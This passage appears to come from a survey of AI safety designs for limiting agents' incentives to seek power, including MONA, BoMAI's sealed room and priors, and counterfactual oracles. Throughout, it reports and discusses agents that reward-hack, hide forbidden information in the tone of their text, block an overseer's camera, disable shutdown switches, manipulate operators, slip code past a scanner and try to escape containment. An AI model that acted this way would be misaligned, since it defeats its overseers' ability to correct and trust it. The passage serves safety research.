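Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can base this estimate on the agent's own explanation or on weeks of research, but not on the action's observed results. In practice, the trainers record whole episodes, split them into single steps, and train on each step as a separate episode. Unlike a contextual bandit algorithm, MONA allows for actions that affect later steps, but it gives no credit for those effects.

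Farquhar and colleagues draw the causal links from an action to everything that contributes to the objective. An agent could gain by controlling any later state or reward under ordinary reinforcement learning, but under MONA it could gain only by controlling the action's immediate result or the reward and approval for that action. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

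### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. In the main comparisons, both methods received the same feedback, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let later rewards reinforce earlier steps.

The first environment was the two-step programming task. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for each problem, and a second model scored them for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote a program and earned reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much.

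After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner had found a trick. When a problem called for sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate tests it hadn't written. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA learner earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests. The instruction to program badly may have affected what both learners tried, so the result is better evidence about the mechanism than about how often ordinary training produces such tricks.

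The second environment used invented loan applications. The applicant's nationality always matched the "correct" decision, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. The model first summarised the application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

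The ordinary learner scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the penalty. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher earning $61,468 and spending $61,113 as having very low debt for her income, and an English teacher with the same figures as having very little disposable income. When the researchers switched the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary learner's score fell sharply. The MONA learner scored about 0.4 and the switch made no difference, so it gave up only the reward that depended on nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary learner still hid it. They suspect the model already avoided the subject before training.

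The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. Each box pushed in earns 1 point. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The approval scores came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. With those scores, a one-step learner pushed in just one box, while learners with long horizons blocked the camera.

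*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for neural networks from the released data. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA did so in 0.0% and 99.9% of cases, respectively. MONA also retrained an agent that began by blocking the camera every time, so it can correct this behavior as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

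It is generous to assume that the overseer knows the right answer, and Heath replaced that overseer with two simple classifiers. One predicted the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of hacking, and Heath used the difference between them as the approval signal. The best run had no hacking, but only 11.9% of its behaviour was as intended. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most configurations only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether MONA remains safe when a learned overseer is good enough to teach the task.

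Farquhar and colleagues also report an inconclusive test with two agents bidding in auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce collusion. The agents tried several signals, including coded opening bids, but never settled on colluding, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

### Foresight against safety

An agent trained with MONA misses good plans that its overseer can't recognise as good. When the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have scored it low, and a MONA agent would then have had no reason to play it. In Go, missing such a move would have no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward is flawed, a high-scoring plan that nobody understands could be a discovery or an exploit, and the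 overseer may be unable to tell which.

An agent trained with MONA can still outperform the person it learns from. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for an action is the total reward an expert would go on to collect after it, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. This is because the agent can pick a better action than the expert would at each point.

Designers can adjust the balance by letting the learner count rewards for a few steps and adding one approval score at the end. In Camera Dropbox, random errors in the approval made the one-step learner less reliable. A somewhat longer horizon restored its performance, but with too long a horizon the agent blocked the camera again. When blocking took two or three boxes instead of one, the horizon could be longer before this happened. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon even to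 learn the task. A longer horizon does not always earn more reward, however. In one small example from the paper, a one-step learner earns 91 and a two-step learner earns −91.

Designers can also adjust how much approval depends on real outcomes. In the most cautious version, the overseer judges whether a step would help her finish the task herself. This excludes plans that she could recognise as good but couldn't carry out, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for her to predict how valuable the step would be if the agent continued the task. She could also consult a prediction market, but in the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high reward, which would raise the approval for a trick she doesn't know about. If she waits for the real outcome and bases her approval on it, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

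In the loan task, a little outcome information in the approval was enough to make the learner convey nationality through tone again. The researchers had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used its score as the approval. The learner returned to using tone because it pushed the frozen model towards the rewarded decision.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. They intended MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

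### An overseer who approves of power

An overseer who supplies an agent's foresight can also supply its reason to seek power. Suppose the ten-day agent's overseer cares only about the total reward, and rates each action on day 1 by the reward she expects from the remaining days. With her rating added to that day's reward, disabling the switch again scores 9 and complying scores 5.5. The agent therefore disables the switch, even though it counts only the present step.

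This is a special case of another theorem in the MONA paper: if approval equals the expected later reward under the best possible policy, the learner adopts a policy that is optimal over the whole task, including any power-seeking that policy involves. This can happen even with a careful, honest overseer, because administrator access and a larger budget help with many tasks. An overseer who forecasts accurately will rate them highly unless she also accounts for the danger.

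Such ratings cause a different problem for a learner that adds them up. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study rewards that mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it. Their model has three states: an ordinary state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and an end with a large reward, here 20. An attempt to move from the ordinary state to the means succeeds with a small probability, here 1/98. From the means, the agent can stay or move to the end, which always returns it to the ordinary state.

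An agent that keeps moving takes 100 steps per cycle on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or 0.19 a step. Suppose the designer's reward is correct except that it assigns 1 instead of −1 to the means. Moving then earns 21 per cycle, or 0.21 a step, but staying at the means earns 1 a step, so the agent stays there indefinitely. Its true reward is −1 a step, the worst possible result.

The third row below scores each state only by its value, meaning how promising it is as a starting point. With the ordinary state set at 0, the means scores 18.62 and the end scores 19.81.

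| Reward the agent maximises | Average per step if it keeps moving | Average per step if it stays at the means |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.19 | −1 |
| True reward, but 1 for the means | 0.21 | 1 |
| Value of each state | 0.38 | 18.62 |

Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value in the reward, however small, has this effect if the end gives enough reward and is hard enough to return to. They also show how value can get mixed into the reward. A common method learns a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, on the assumption that people judge only what happens in the clip. If people also consider where each clip leaves the agent, and each comparison is between single moves from the same state, the learned reward is exactly the value plus a constant. Something similar happened in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*,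 where an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung.

Power is useful for almost any goal, so a reward learned in this way could lead a far-sighted agent to accumulate power for its own sake. Marklund and colleagues describe an odd version of this problem involving shutdown. If people want the agent to shut down, they may value steps towards shutdown, and the agent could then stay on to keep collecting reward for those steps.

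The same ratings do no harm to a one-step learner in this model. With each rating at its mean, it compares 19.81 for moving with 18.62 for staying, and it moves. A learner that adds up two ratings never moves, because staying once and then moving gives 18.62 + 19.81 = 38.43, while moving at once gives 19.81 + 0, and it faces the same comparison at every step. The longer-horizon version of MONA avoids this because it adds approval only once, at the end. A one-step learner needs the overseer only to rank the available actions correctly, while a far-sighted learner also depends on the sizes of the ratings.

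### How far the replies go

An overseer who rates disabling the switch above complying has put the two in the wrong order. She can correct this by giving a low rating to any step that disables a switch, however much it would help with the task. But she has to recognise such steps and accept losing the work they would have made possible.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that the overseer doesn't have to recognise every dangerous plan. They imagine an agent that earns money by sending ransomware, with a scanner checking its outgoing code. Ordinary reinforcement learning could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, since uncaught code earns more. Under MONA, the agent is rewarded for compressing the code only if doing so looks useful to the overseer. This holds even if she has never thought about scanners. The agent therefore has an incentive to acquire power only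 if that looks useful to her. This restricts hidden strategies, but it does little about power that she can see and wants the agent to have.

The designers can also make each step too small to do unacceptable damage. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that people can judge single actions more easily than long plans, and that a trick confined to one step is more likely to be useless than dangerous. For example, the programming agent sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. But they concede that a path to disaster could look best to people at every step. An agent could, for instance, gain a little more access each week, always for a good reason.

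One reader of the post raised the opposite worry, that agents trained this way would learn to impress their judges and get nothing done. Rohin Shah replied with the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu page, but she would then see the mistake and approve going back, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. His reply assumes a fairly weak agent and an overseer who can recognise progress.

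MONA also doesn't determine what goals a trained agent will have. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might reason about its own situation and use a single step to commit its later steps to a goal that training never rewarded.

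## An agent in a sealed room whose prior disfavours outside influence on reward

MONA cuts the agent's horizon to a single step and relies on an overseer for foresight. An agent could keep a longer horizon and still have no use for outside power if its effects on the outside world came too late to change its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) introduced such an agent, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). BoMAI works in a sealed room with one person and counts only the reward from the current episode, which ends before the door opens. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), by the same researchers, refined its prior.

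BoMAI is a variant of AIXI, Hutter's earlier theoretical agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and plans for the highest total reward. No computer could run it, but its definition is exact enough to prove things about. Cohen and colleagues expect that AIXI would learn that its reward depends on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. It would then seize control of those keys, and of anyone who might take them back, if it could find a way.

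### The room and the door

At each step, BoMAI prints a short text on a screen, and a human operator types back a text and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can leave by pressing a button that opens the room's only door. Before the door opens, the computer completes the episode by entering a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode, and a time limit stops any episode from lasting forever. The operator is there to score work that no program can score, such as a research proposal, and not to act as a guard.

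Suppose an episode has ten steps and the agent can earn 0.6 a step by doing its task, for a total of 6. If it instead persuades the operator after four steps to leave the room and put it in charge of a bank, it will earn at most 4, because the rewards for the remaining six steps become 0. If it waits until the last step to send the operator out, it already has all ten rewards, and controlling a bank or even the whole world can't add to them.

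Power inside the room is still useful to the agent. It gains from anything that makes the operator more generous, and it loses reward if he leaves early, so it also has a reason to keep him from leaving.

The argument needs a room that lets nothing out, and an appendix to Cohen and colleagues' 2019 paper sketches one. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio signals. He types by interrupting laser beams, so he never touches the hardware. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the computer erases its memory and explosives destroy the whole apparatus. Cohen and colleagues think the operator's job would be much safer than a coal miner's or an astronaut's. They also consider whether he could signal by blocking neutrinos, but a person blocks only about one every few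 years. Vibrations could escape through the solid supports that hold up the glass box, and the appendix suggests a strategy for damping them but doesn't give a full design.

In an online post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), Cohen invited criticism of the proposal and offered cash prizes for good comments. One reader would not trust any such room to hold a superintelligent system, because the system might understand physics better than the room's builders. Cohen replied that a person with a limited supply of energy very probably has no other way to send a signal, and that if physicists ever discovered one, the operators could shut BoMAI down or change the room.

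### Learning from a mentor

BoMAI has to learn how its surroundings work. At the start of an episode, it chooses the world-model that is most probable given its prior and its experience so far. It then follows the plan that earns the most reward in that episode according to that model.

It also has to explore. A bandit that tries headlines at random can afford its mistakes, but some actions in the wider world cannot be undone. Cohen wrote in the forum discussion that the cleverer exploration rules he had considered would make an agent insatiably curious. It would have to try killing everyone, just to check that this wasn't "a weird cheat code". BoMAI therefore hands whole episodes to a human mentor, a different person from the operator, who chooses the actions while BoMAI watches. The probability that the mentor takes an episode is

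p = min{1, η × expected information gain}

The expected information gain measures how much BoMAI expects its probabilities for world-models and for the mentor's possible policies to change if the mentor takes over. If the designer sets the constant η to 0.5 and the expected gain is 0.2, the mentor controls the episode with a probability of 10%.

The probability p that BoMAI explores in an episode shrinks because the total information it can expect to gain is finite. Cohen and colleagues ensure this by requiring a prior with finite uncertainty. In each episode, BoMAI expects to gain at least p times the gain from exploring. Since p is proportional to the gain from exploring (up to its ceiling of 1), BoMAI's expected gain is at least a constant times p². The expected sum of p² over all episodes is therefore finite. Roughly speaking, this means p falls faster than 1/√i, where *i* is the number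 of the episode. The value of 1/√i is 10% at the hundredth episode and 1% at the ten-thousandth.

The result doesn't guarantee that BoMAI ever stops calling on the mentor. If it did so in episode i with probability 1/i, the squares of these probabilities would have a finite sum, but it would still call on the mentor infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues suggest dismissing the mentor once BoMAI performs well enough, though further improvement is then no longer guaranteed.

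Their theorem about capability compares the reward BoMAI can expect in episode *i*, V_B(i), with the reward the mentor could expect in its place, V_h(i):

lim inf [V_B(i) − V_h(i)] ≥ 0 as i → ∞

For any margin, however small, BoMAI does worse than the mentor by more than that margin only finitely many times. Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence. They expect, but haven't proved, that BoMAI will do far better than the mentor, because people rarely learn all they could from what they observe.

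The theorem assumes the prior gives some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy. The set of world-models must therefore be vast, and some must simulate the entire world. Cohen and colleagues describe BoMAI as "wildly intractable" and offer it as a guide for designing agents that computers could run.

### A rival account of reward

Outside power is in fact useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI acts on its beliefs, which may be wrong. After the operator types a reward, the computer stores it in memory, so the reward could be described as either the number the operator enters or the number the memory cell holds at some later time, such as a year later.

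| Event | Predicted reward if it is what the operator enters | Predicted reward if it is what memory later holds |
|---|---|---|
| The operator enters 0.6 and nobody touches the memory | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The operator enters 0.6 and someone later changes the cell to 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

The two world-models agree on-policy, for the actions the agent actually takes, as long as those actions never lead to tampering. They disagree only off-policy, about actions the agent could take but doesn't. By Bayes' rule,

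odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under one model ÷ its probability under the other)

Without tampering, the last factor is always 1, so even a million ordinary episodes don't change the prior odds. If the prior favours the memory model by three to one, BoMAI will plan with it. Under that model, the reward can still change after the episode ends. The best plan may be to trick the operator so that, once outside, he starts a process that ends with someone changing the cell. BoMAI would then have the usual reasons to acquire power.

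Cohen and colleagues conclude from this case that an agent may interfere with the outside world because its own model contains an incentive to do so, even if a diagram of the real causes of its reward contains none.

### A prior that charges for memory

Since the evidence cannot separate the two models, the prior has to. Each of BoMAI's world-models is a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite number of internal states and fixed rules for reading and writing symbols on tapes. These machines have two work tapes for their calculations. One has a limited length of ℓ cells, and the other is endless. They work in two phases:

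1. During an episode, the machine reads each of the agent's actions and writes out an observation and a reward. It can calculate on the short tape, but it cannot move along the endless one.
2. Between episodes, the machine can use the endless tape freely, but it cannot write any observations or rewards.

A machine can also read random bits, so its predictions may be probabilities.

During an episode, a machine could represent the model in which the reward is what the operator enters without simulating the outside world. It only has to track the room, including the operator, because these determine what he types. After the episode, it uses the endless tape to work out everything that happened outside in the meantime, and what the operator did after he left. Because the room is sealed, this delay doesn't make its predictions less accurate.

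The memory model has to do this work during the episode, because the reward it outputs then depends on what will happen outside as a result of the agent's actions. It therefore has to fit a simulation of those outside events onto the short tape, alongside its simulation of the room.

The prior penalises the length of that tape. The 2021 paper sets the weight of a world-model in proportion to

β^Space ÷ (S² × N_S), where Space = ℓ + log₂ S

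Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses, S is the machine's number of internal states, and N_S is the number of different machines with that many states. The formula includes log₂ S because doubling the number of states adds as much storage as one more cell. The 2019 paper used a simpler penalty of β^ℓ.

Suppose β is 0.5 and two models have the same number of states, but one needs 20 more bits of memory during an episode. The starting weight of the model that needs more memory is 0.5²⁰ times the other's, or about one millionth. With β at 0.9 the ratio would be about one eighth, and with β at 0.1 it would be 10⁻²⁰.

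The penalty applies once, while evidence accumulates with every episode. If the larger model gave each episode's events a probability 1% higher than the smaller one did, it would overcome the millionfold handicap in about 1,400 episodes. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, made this point in the 2019 discussion about an earlier prior that penalised computing time. The penalty can permanently favour one model over another that predicts equally well, as with the two in the table, but it only delays a model that predicts better.

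A very small β also makes BoMAI slower to gain useful knowledge, because the prior penalises memory used to model the operator's expertise as heavily as memory used to model the outside world. Cohen suggested, again about the earlier prior, that designers could start with a severe penalty and gradually relax it. Wei Dai replied that they would still need to know where to stop, and that finding out by trial and error would not be safe.

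### The theorem about ambition

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model "benign" if the reward it predicts corresponds to some real quantity that actions in the current episode cannot affect through the outside world. The number the operator enters is such a quantity, unlike the number in memory a year later. An agent that plans with a benign model has no reason to seek outside power, and they call it unambitious.

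Their theorem depends on the Space Requirements Assumption. It says that any world-model that is not benign, but predicts accurately enough on-policy, uses more memory during an episode than the true model of the environment. Both models have to track the room, and the intuition is that tracking outside events as well must take extra space. Under this assumption,

lim P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI's chosen model is always benign) = 1 as β → 0

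In the proof, BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes as accurate on-policy as one likes. If β is small enough, it also eventually uses no more memory than the true model, with probability close to 1. By the assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign would use more memory than the true one, so the chosen model must be benign.

The second fact holds because, in Bayesian learning, a false hypothesis seldom outpredicts the truth by a large factor. If β is small enough, the true model starts out 1,000 times as probable as all the models that use more memory combined. The chance that this group of models keeps returning to the lead forever is then less than 1 in 1,000.

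Designers can't tell from the theorem which β is small enough, since that depends on an environment nobody can fully describe. The theorem also doesn't limit how many episodes may pass before BoMAI becomes unambitious, or what it may do in them. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would be safe much earlier, because it would soon learn, especially from episodes led by the mentor, that opening the door ends its reward. It should learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They admit that this argument is "hand-waving". The argument also deals mainly with the door, but an agent could know what opening the door does and still believe that its reward is whatever the memory later holds.

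The assumption could fail if simulating the outside world took almost no extra memory. David Krueger, the first author of the experiments with myopic learners and population-based training, won a prize in the forum discussion for raising a similar worry. To predict what the operator will type, a model may have to simulate his thoughts about what will happen after he leaves, and could reuse that work to predict what actually will happen. Cohen answered that the operator would not imagine everything relevant, so some extra work would remain. Krueger was commenting on an earlier assumption about wasted computing time, but the same doubt applies to memory.

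### Ten environments

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence on the OpenAI Gym leaderboard, a public list of programs written for standard test environments, such as balancing a pole on a cart. From the programs that used neural networks and scored above the median, they picked the one for each environment whose widest hidden layer was narrowest, and used that width as a rough measure of memory. They measured each environment's size by the number of variables describing its state.

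| Environment | State variables | Width of the widest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car (continuous) | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 64 |
| Lunar lander (continuous) | 8 | 128 |
| Walker | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| Bipedal walker | 24 | 400 |
| Bipedal walker (hardcore) | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger environments generally had wider networks, but the relationship is loose. The pendulum has more variables than the mountain car but needed less than half the network width. The two bipedal walkers have the same number of variables, yet their network widths differ by a factor of four. Programmers also tend to pick widths such as 64 or 128 by convention, and leaderboards don't reward them for finding the smallest network that works.

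Even a perfect correlation would be weak evidence about BoMAI. Programs like these need to choose good actions, which can take much less memory than predicting everything that follows from them. The assumption also concerns a room and the same room plus the world around it, while the table compares unrelated tasks. Cohen and colleagues do not claim to settle the matter. They propose testing whether modelling an environment takes more memory than modelling another that it strictly contains, but they found no existing data on this.

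### Whether the proof needs the prior

The design was different in 2019, when it included Cohen's "amnesia antechamber", which was supposed to make the operator forget, and a prior that penalised slow world-models. Both were meant to defeat the memory model. In the discussion, Paul Christiano, who had proposed approval-directed agents, asked why a theorem about the limit needed either of them.

He argued that whenever BoMAI tries to tamper, the memory model and the intended model must be predicting different things. If the intended model is right, each attempt lowers the memory model's probability, so there can be only finitely many attempts. For example, if the prior favoured the memory model by a million to one and each failed attempt cut those odds tenfold, the attempts would stop after about six. BoMAI would then be benign without any special mechanism.

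Cohen accepted the logic but said he had wanted a proof that did not depend on dangerous behaviour along the way. Any of those six attempts could be the disaster the design is meant to prevent. The argument also assumes, as Christiano said, that no attempt succeeds in corrupting the memory. Christiano replied that Cohen's aim was stronger than what the theorem established. The theorem would still hold if BoMAI misbehaved any finite number of times. He also doubted that the machinery met the stronger aim, since many things similar to memory could cause the same trouble. Cohen answered that the real achievement was the method of proof, in which BoMAI's predictions about untried actions become harmless without ever being tested.

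The 2021 theorem has the same form, so Christiano's objection still applies. The argument for the prior is that it should make the memory model improbable from the first episode, but the theorem does not prove this.

Christiano's other technical objection was to the earlier prior itself. The prior favoured world-models that had short descriptions and ran quickly during an episode, but it didn't count the time needed to generate the description. A short program could therefore take any amount of time to calculate the right prediction for every possible sequence of actions and observations in the first N episodes, and store the results in a look-up table. The finished model would only read from the table, so it would avoid nearly all of the speed penalty while adding only a few bits to its description. Using deliberately conservative numbers, Christiano estimated that the penalty would have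 no effect until N exceeded a value of the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

Cohen conceded that he hadn't noticed how bad this problem was before the limit. In May 2019 he made the prior depend on the machine's number of states. By February 2020 he had replaced this with the penalty on memory, which also made the antechamber unnecessary. A look-up table now needs extra states or extra cells on the short tape, and the 2021 prior penalises both.

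Wei Dai won the largest prize, $120, for a stranger objection. A set of world-models that includes every computable hypothesis will include some that simulate intelligent beings. Those beings might predict BoMAI's observations accurately until their model became the most probable one, then change their predictions to steer BoMAI's actions. Cohen replied that a model that predicts well and later gives misleading predictions should need a longer description than one that only predicts well. Wei Dai thought the reverse was possible, because a short description of an intelligent being might be enough to generate a prediction method that would take many bits to write out directly. They didn't resolve this. The later prior limits memory only during the episode and doesn't limit calculation between episodes, so it doesn't clearly exclude such models.

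### Answers that please the operator

Even if BoMAI has no goals outside the room, it maximises the reward the operator types in, and he can only reward answers that convince him. Christiano complained that users would get "answers that look good to a human" rather than answers that are good. Anyone who relied on such answers would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

Cohen's main reply was that bad answers are not catastrophic, so people could keep adjusting the setup until the answers improved. A cancer researcher could ask BoMAI for a proposal, test it outside, and return better informed if it failed. In the next episode she could ask for the best argument against the new proposal. Wei Dai pointed out that BoMAI would optimise that argument for persuasiveness too, so she would need a reply to it, then a reply to the reply, and so on through an exponentially growing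 tree of arguments.

The 2021 paper describes two variants that might give better answers. One puts two competing agents in the room to debate a question in front of the operator, and both lose if the door opens before they finish. The other rewards BoMAI for improving the operator's predictions. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of an event and enters how probable he thinks it is. BoMAI's objective is the logarithm of the probability he gave to what actually happens. If the event occurs, BoMAI scores −0.22 if he said 80% and −1.61 if he said 20%. BoMAI treats the outcome as independent of its own actions when predicting it, so it has no reason to rig the event. It would still need to be confined to the room, because an agent that could act outside might replace the operator with a better forecaster.

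Wei Dai was more worried about manipulation than about poor answers. He gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI gets more reward by saying no, because its remaining rewards will be zero if the operator leaves for hospital. In this case the sealed room gives BoMAI an ordinary incentive to avoid being cut off.

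He also put the probability above 90% that, given long enough episodes and answers, BoMAI's best strategy would be hypnosis or something like it. It might talk the operator into a world view that implied he should be generous to it. The operator might then go home and spread that world view, which could do lasting harm even though BoMAI's goal did not concern the outside world. Wei Dai therefore objected to calling the agent "benign", and Cohen changed the title to "unambitious".

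Cohen thought such a disaster unlikely because nothing in BoMAI's objective pushes towards it. He compared it to the fear that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a possibility that was reasonable to check but unlikely. If manipulation did occur, he said, a second person could watch the operator and end the episode at any sign of it. Wei Dai answered that designers who blocked each form of manipulation as they found it and then tried again would become more likely to stumble on a catastrophic one.

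Another participant thought the design was safe because the operator was easy to manipulate. An agent that can get full reward by manipulating one person need not try anything harder, so making the operator more resistant would make escape more attractive. Cohen disagreed. He thought the design was safe because the agent had no goals outside the room, which held "if and only if the box is secure".

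The papers also consider whether BoMAI might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause harm outside unless he rewards it. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can affect the outside world only through him, so he can defeat the threat by doing nothing after he leaves. This is convincing unless the operator leaves with a new world view that has impaired his judgement.

### Whether belief would be enough

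One commenter liked the distinction between an agent that cannot influence the outside world and one that believes it cannot. They asked whether the belief alone might bring some of the benefit, even without a working room.

In the short run, a prior that favours a model in which the outside world is frozen would give BoMAI no reason to seek outside power, because BoMAI plans with its world-model and would expect no extra reward from that power. But BoMAI keeps learning, and evidence of leaks from the room could outweigh the prior. Suppose the room leaks in one episode out of every hundred, perhaps because the operator has brought in a phone, and outside events then affect the reward. Suppose also that in each of those episodes, a model that allows for the leak gives the observations twice the probability that the frozen model does. Twenty leaks, which would take about 2,000 episodes, would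 cancel a millionfold advantage in the prior.

The proof would also fail. If outside events can affect the reward during an episode, the true model has to track them, so it isn't benign. The Space Requirements Assumption would then require the true model to use more memory than itself. A leak causes this problem only if its effects return before the episode ends. BoMAI would still gain nothing from a message that got out but had no effect until after the episode.

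Another reader argued that the room was unnecessary, since an agent that doesn't want to get out doesn't need a secure room, and an agent that can't get out doesn't need to be safe. But BoMAI has no motive to influence the outside world only while the room prevents it from doing so in time to affect its reward. The room makes it true that BoMAI's outside influence can't affect its reward, and the prior is meant to make BoMAI believe this even about actions it has never tried. Without the room, a designer would have to stop the agent from learning that this belief is false, or make it plan on a belief it knows to be false.

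## Planning on beliefs that are deliberately false

Without a sealed room like BoMAI's, a designer could give an agent a false belief that power is useless, or let it learn the truth but plan as though something else were true. Either method may make the agent worse at its work.

### The dogmatic prior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that a suitable prior can make AIXI, the theoretical agent behind BoMAI, follow any policy that a computer program could carry out, as long as the policy's expected future reward is not too low. Leike and Hutter add one hypothesis to an ordinary universal prior, which gives some probability to every computable environment. The added hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary prior while the agent follows the chosen policy. Once the agent departs from that policy, the hypothesis predicts a reward of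 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell".

The new prior gives the hell hypothesis a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. After rescaling, the agent believes in hell with probability 1/(1 + ε). Obedience never changes this figure, because the two hypotheses agree about everything an obedient agent sees. If the best possible future is worth 1, then

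value of departing ≤ ε/(1 + ε) < ε

Obeying is therefore the only optimal choice whenever the agent expects it to be worth more than ε.

Suppose the ten-day agent is 99% sure that touching its switch will end all reward. It could get at most 10 in ten days, so touching the switch has an expected reward of at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, compared with 5.5 for complying. The agent therefore never tests its belief, which is wrong only off-policy, that is, about actions the agent doesn't take. BoMAI's penalty on memory is meant to make a similar belief improbable, a false account of reward that is also wrong only off-policy.

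The threat stops working when the agent expects little reward for obeying. If the agent learns that its operators will certainly shut it down before it earns anything, complying is worth 0. Disabling the switch is still worth 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, so the agent disables it. The belief can also be lost by accident. If the agent disobeys once by mistake and then receives any reward above 0, it learns that the hell hypothesis is false, because that hypothesis rules out such a reward. Leike and Hutter were criticising AIXI and recommended extra exploration as a remedy for bad priors, but a designer who wanted to keep this prior would have to prevent exploration.

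The designer must also write the whole policy in advance, and the theorem holds even if that policy is useless or harmful. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the result to a wider class of priors by pairing every environment with one that behaves identically until the agent departs from the policy.

Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Every hypothesis under this prior scrambles the agent's actions with a string of random bits. Averaged over all the strings, every plan has the same expected reward, so the agent gains nothing by seeking power or by doing its job. A practical design needs a narrower false belief that removes only the incentive to seek power.

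### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It can still gain influence if its answers manipulate the people who read them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer.

Suppose someone asks for a company's profit in three months' time. With a small probability, a random process hides the answer from everyone, an event they call an erasure. An automatic system then waits three months and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives 0 and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Writing F for the true profit and *o* for the oracle's answer, one suitable reward is

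R = −(F − o)² after an erasure, and 0 otherwise

The oracle does best by forecasting the profit it expects if nobody reads the forecast. An answer that persuaded readers to release the oracle would gain it nothing, because they would see the answer only after the oracle had received a reward of 0.

The oracle doesn't need a false belief. It can know that people read 99% of its answers, but its reward in those cases is 0 whatever it writes, so it chooses as if erasure were certain. This is the equivalence between prior and utility from the ten-day example, and it has the same weakness if the oracle can influence the event. Under the squared-error score, an erasure can only lower the oracle's reward, so the oracle would gain by preventing one.

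*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world people live in.

The price is accuracy, because the oracle describes a world without its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When the public reads a forecast, a company makes 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, this gives:

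| Forecast the public reads | Actual profit |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 8 | 9 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts were erased, but its error on published forecasts never disappeared. A trained oracle forecasts 6, and the company makes 7.8 after the forecast is published. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would answer 10.5, and publishing that forecast would make it come true. The counterfactual design removes the motive for such self-fulfilling prophecies, but it also prevents the oracle from giving the one forecast that would be correct once published.

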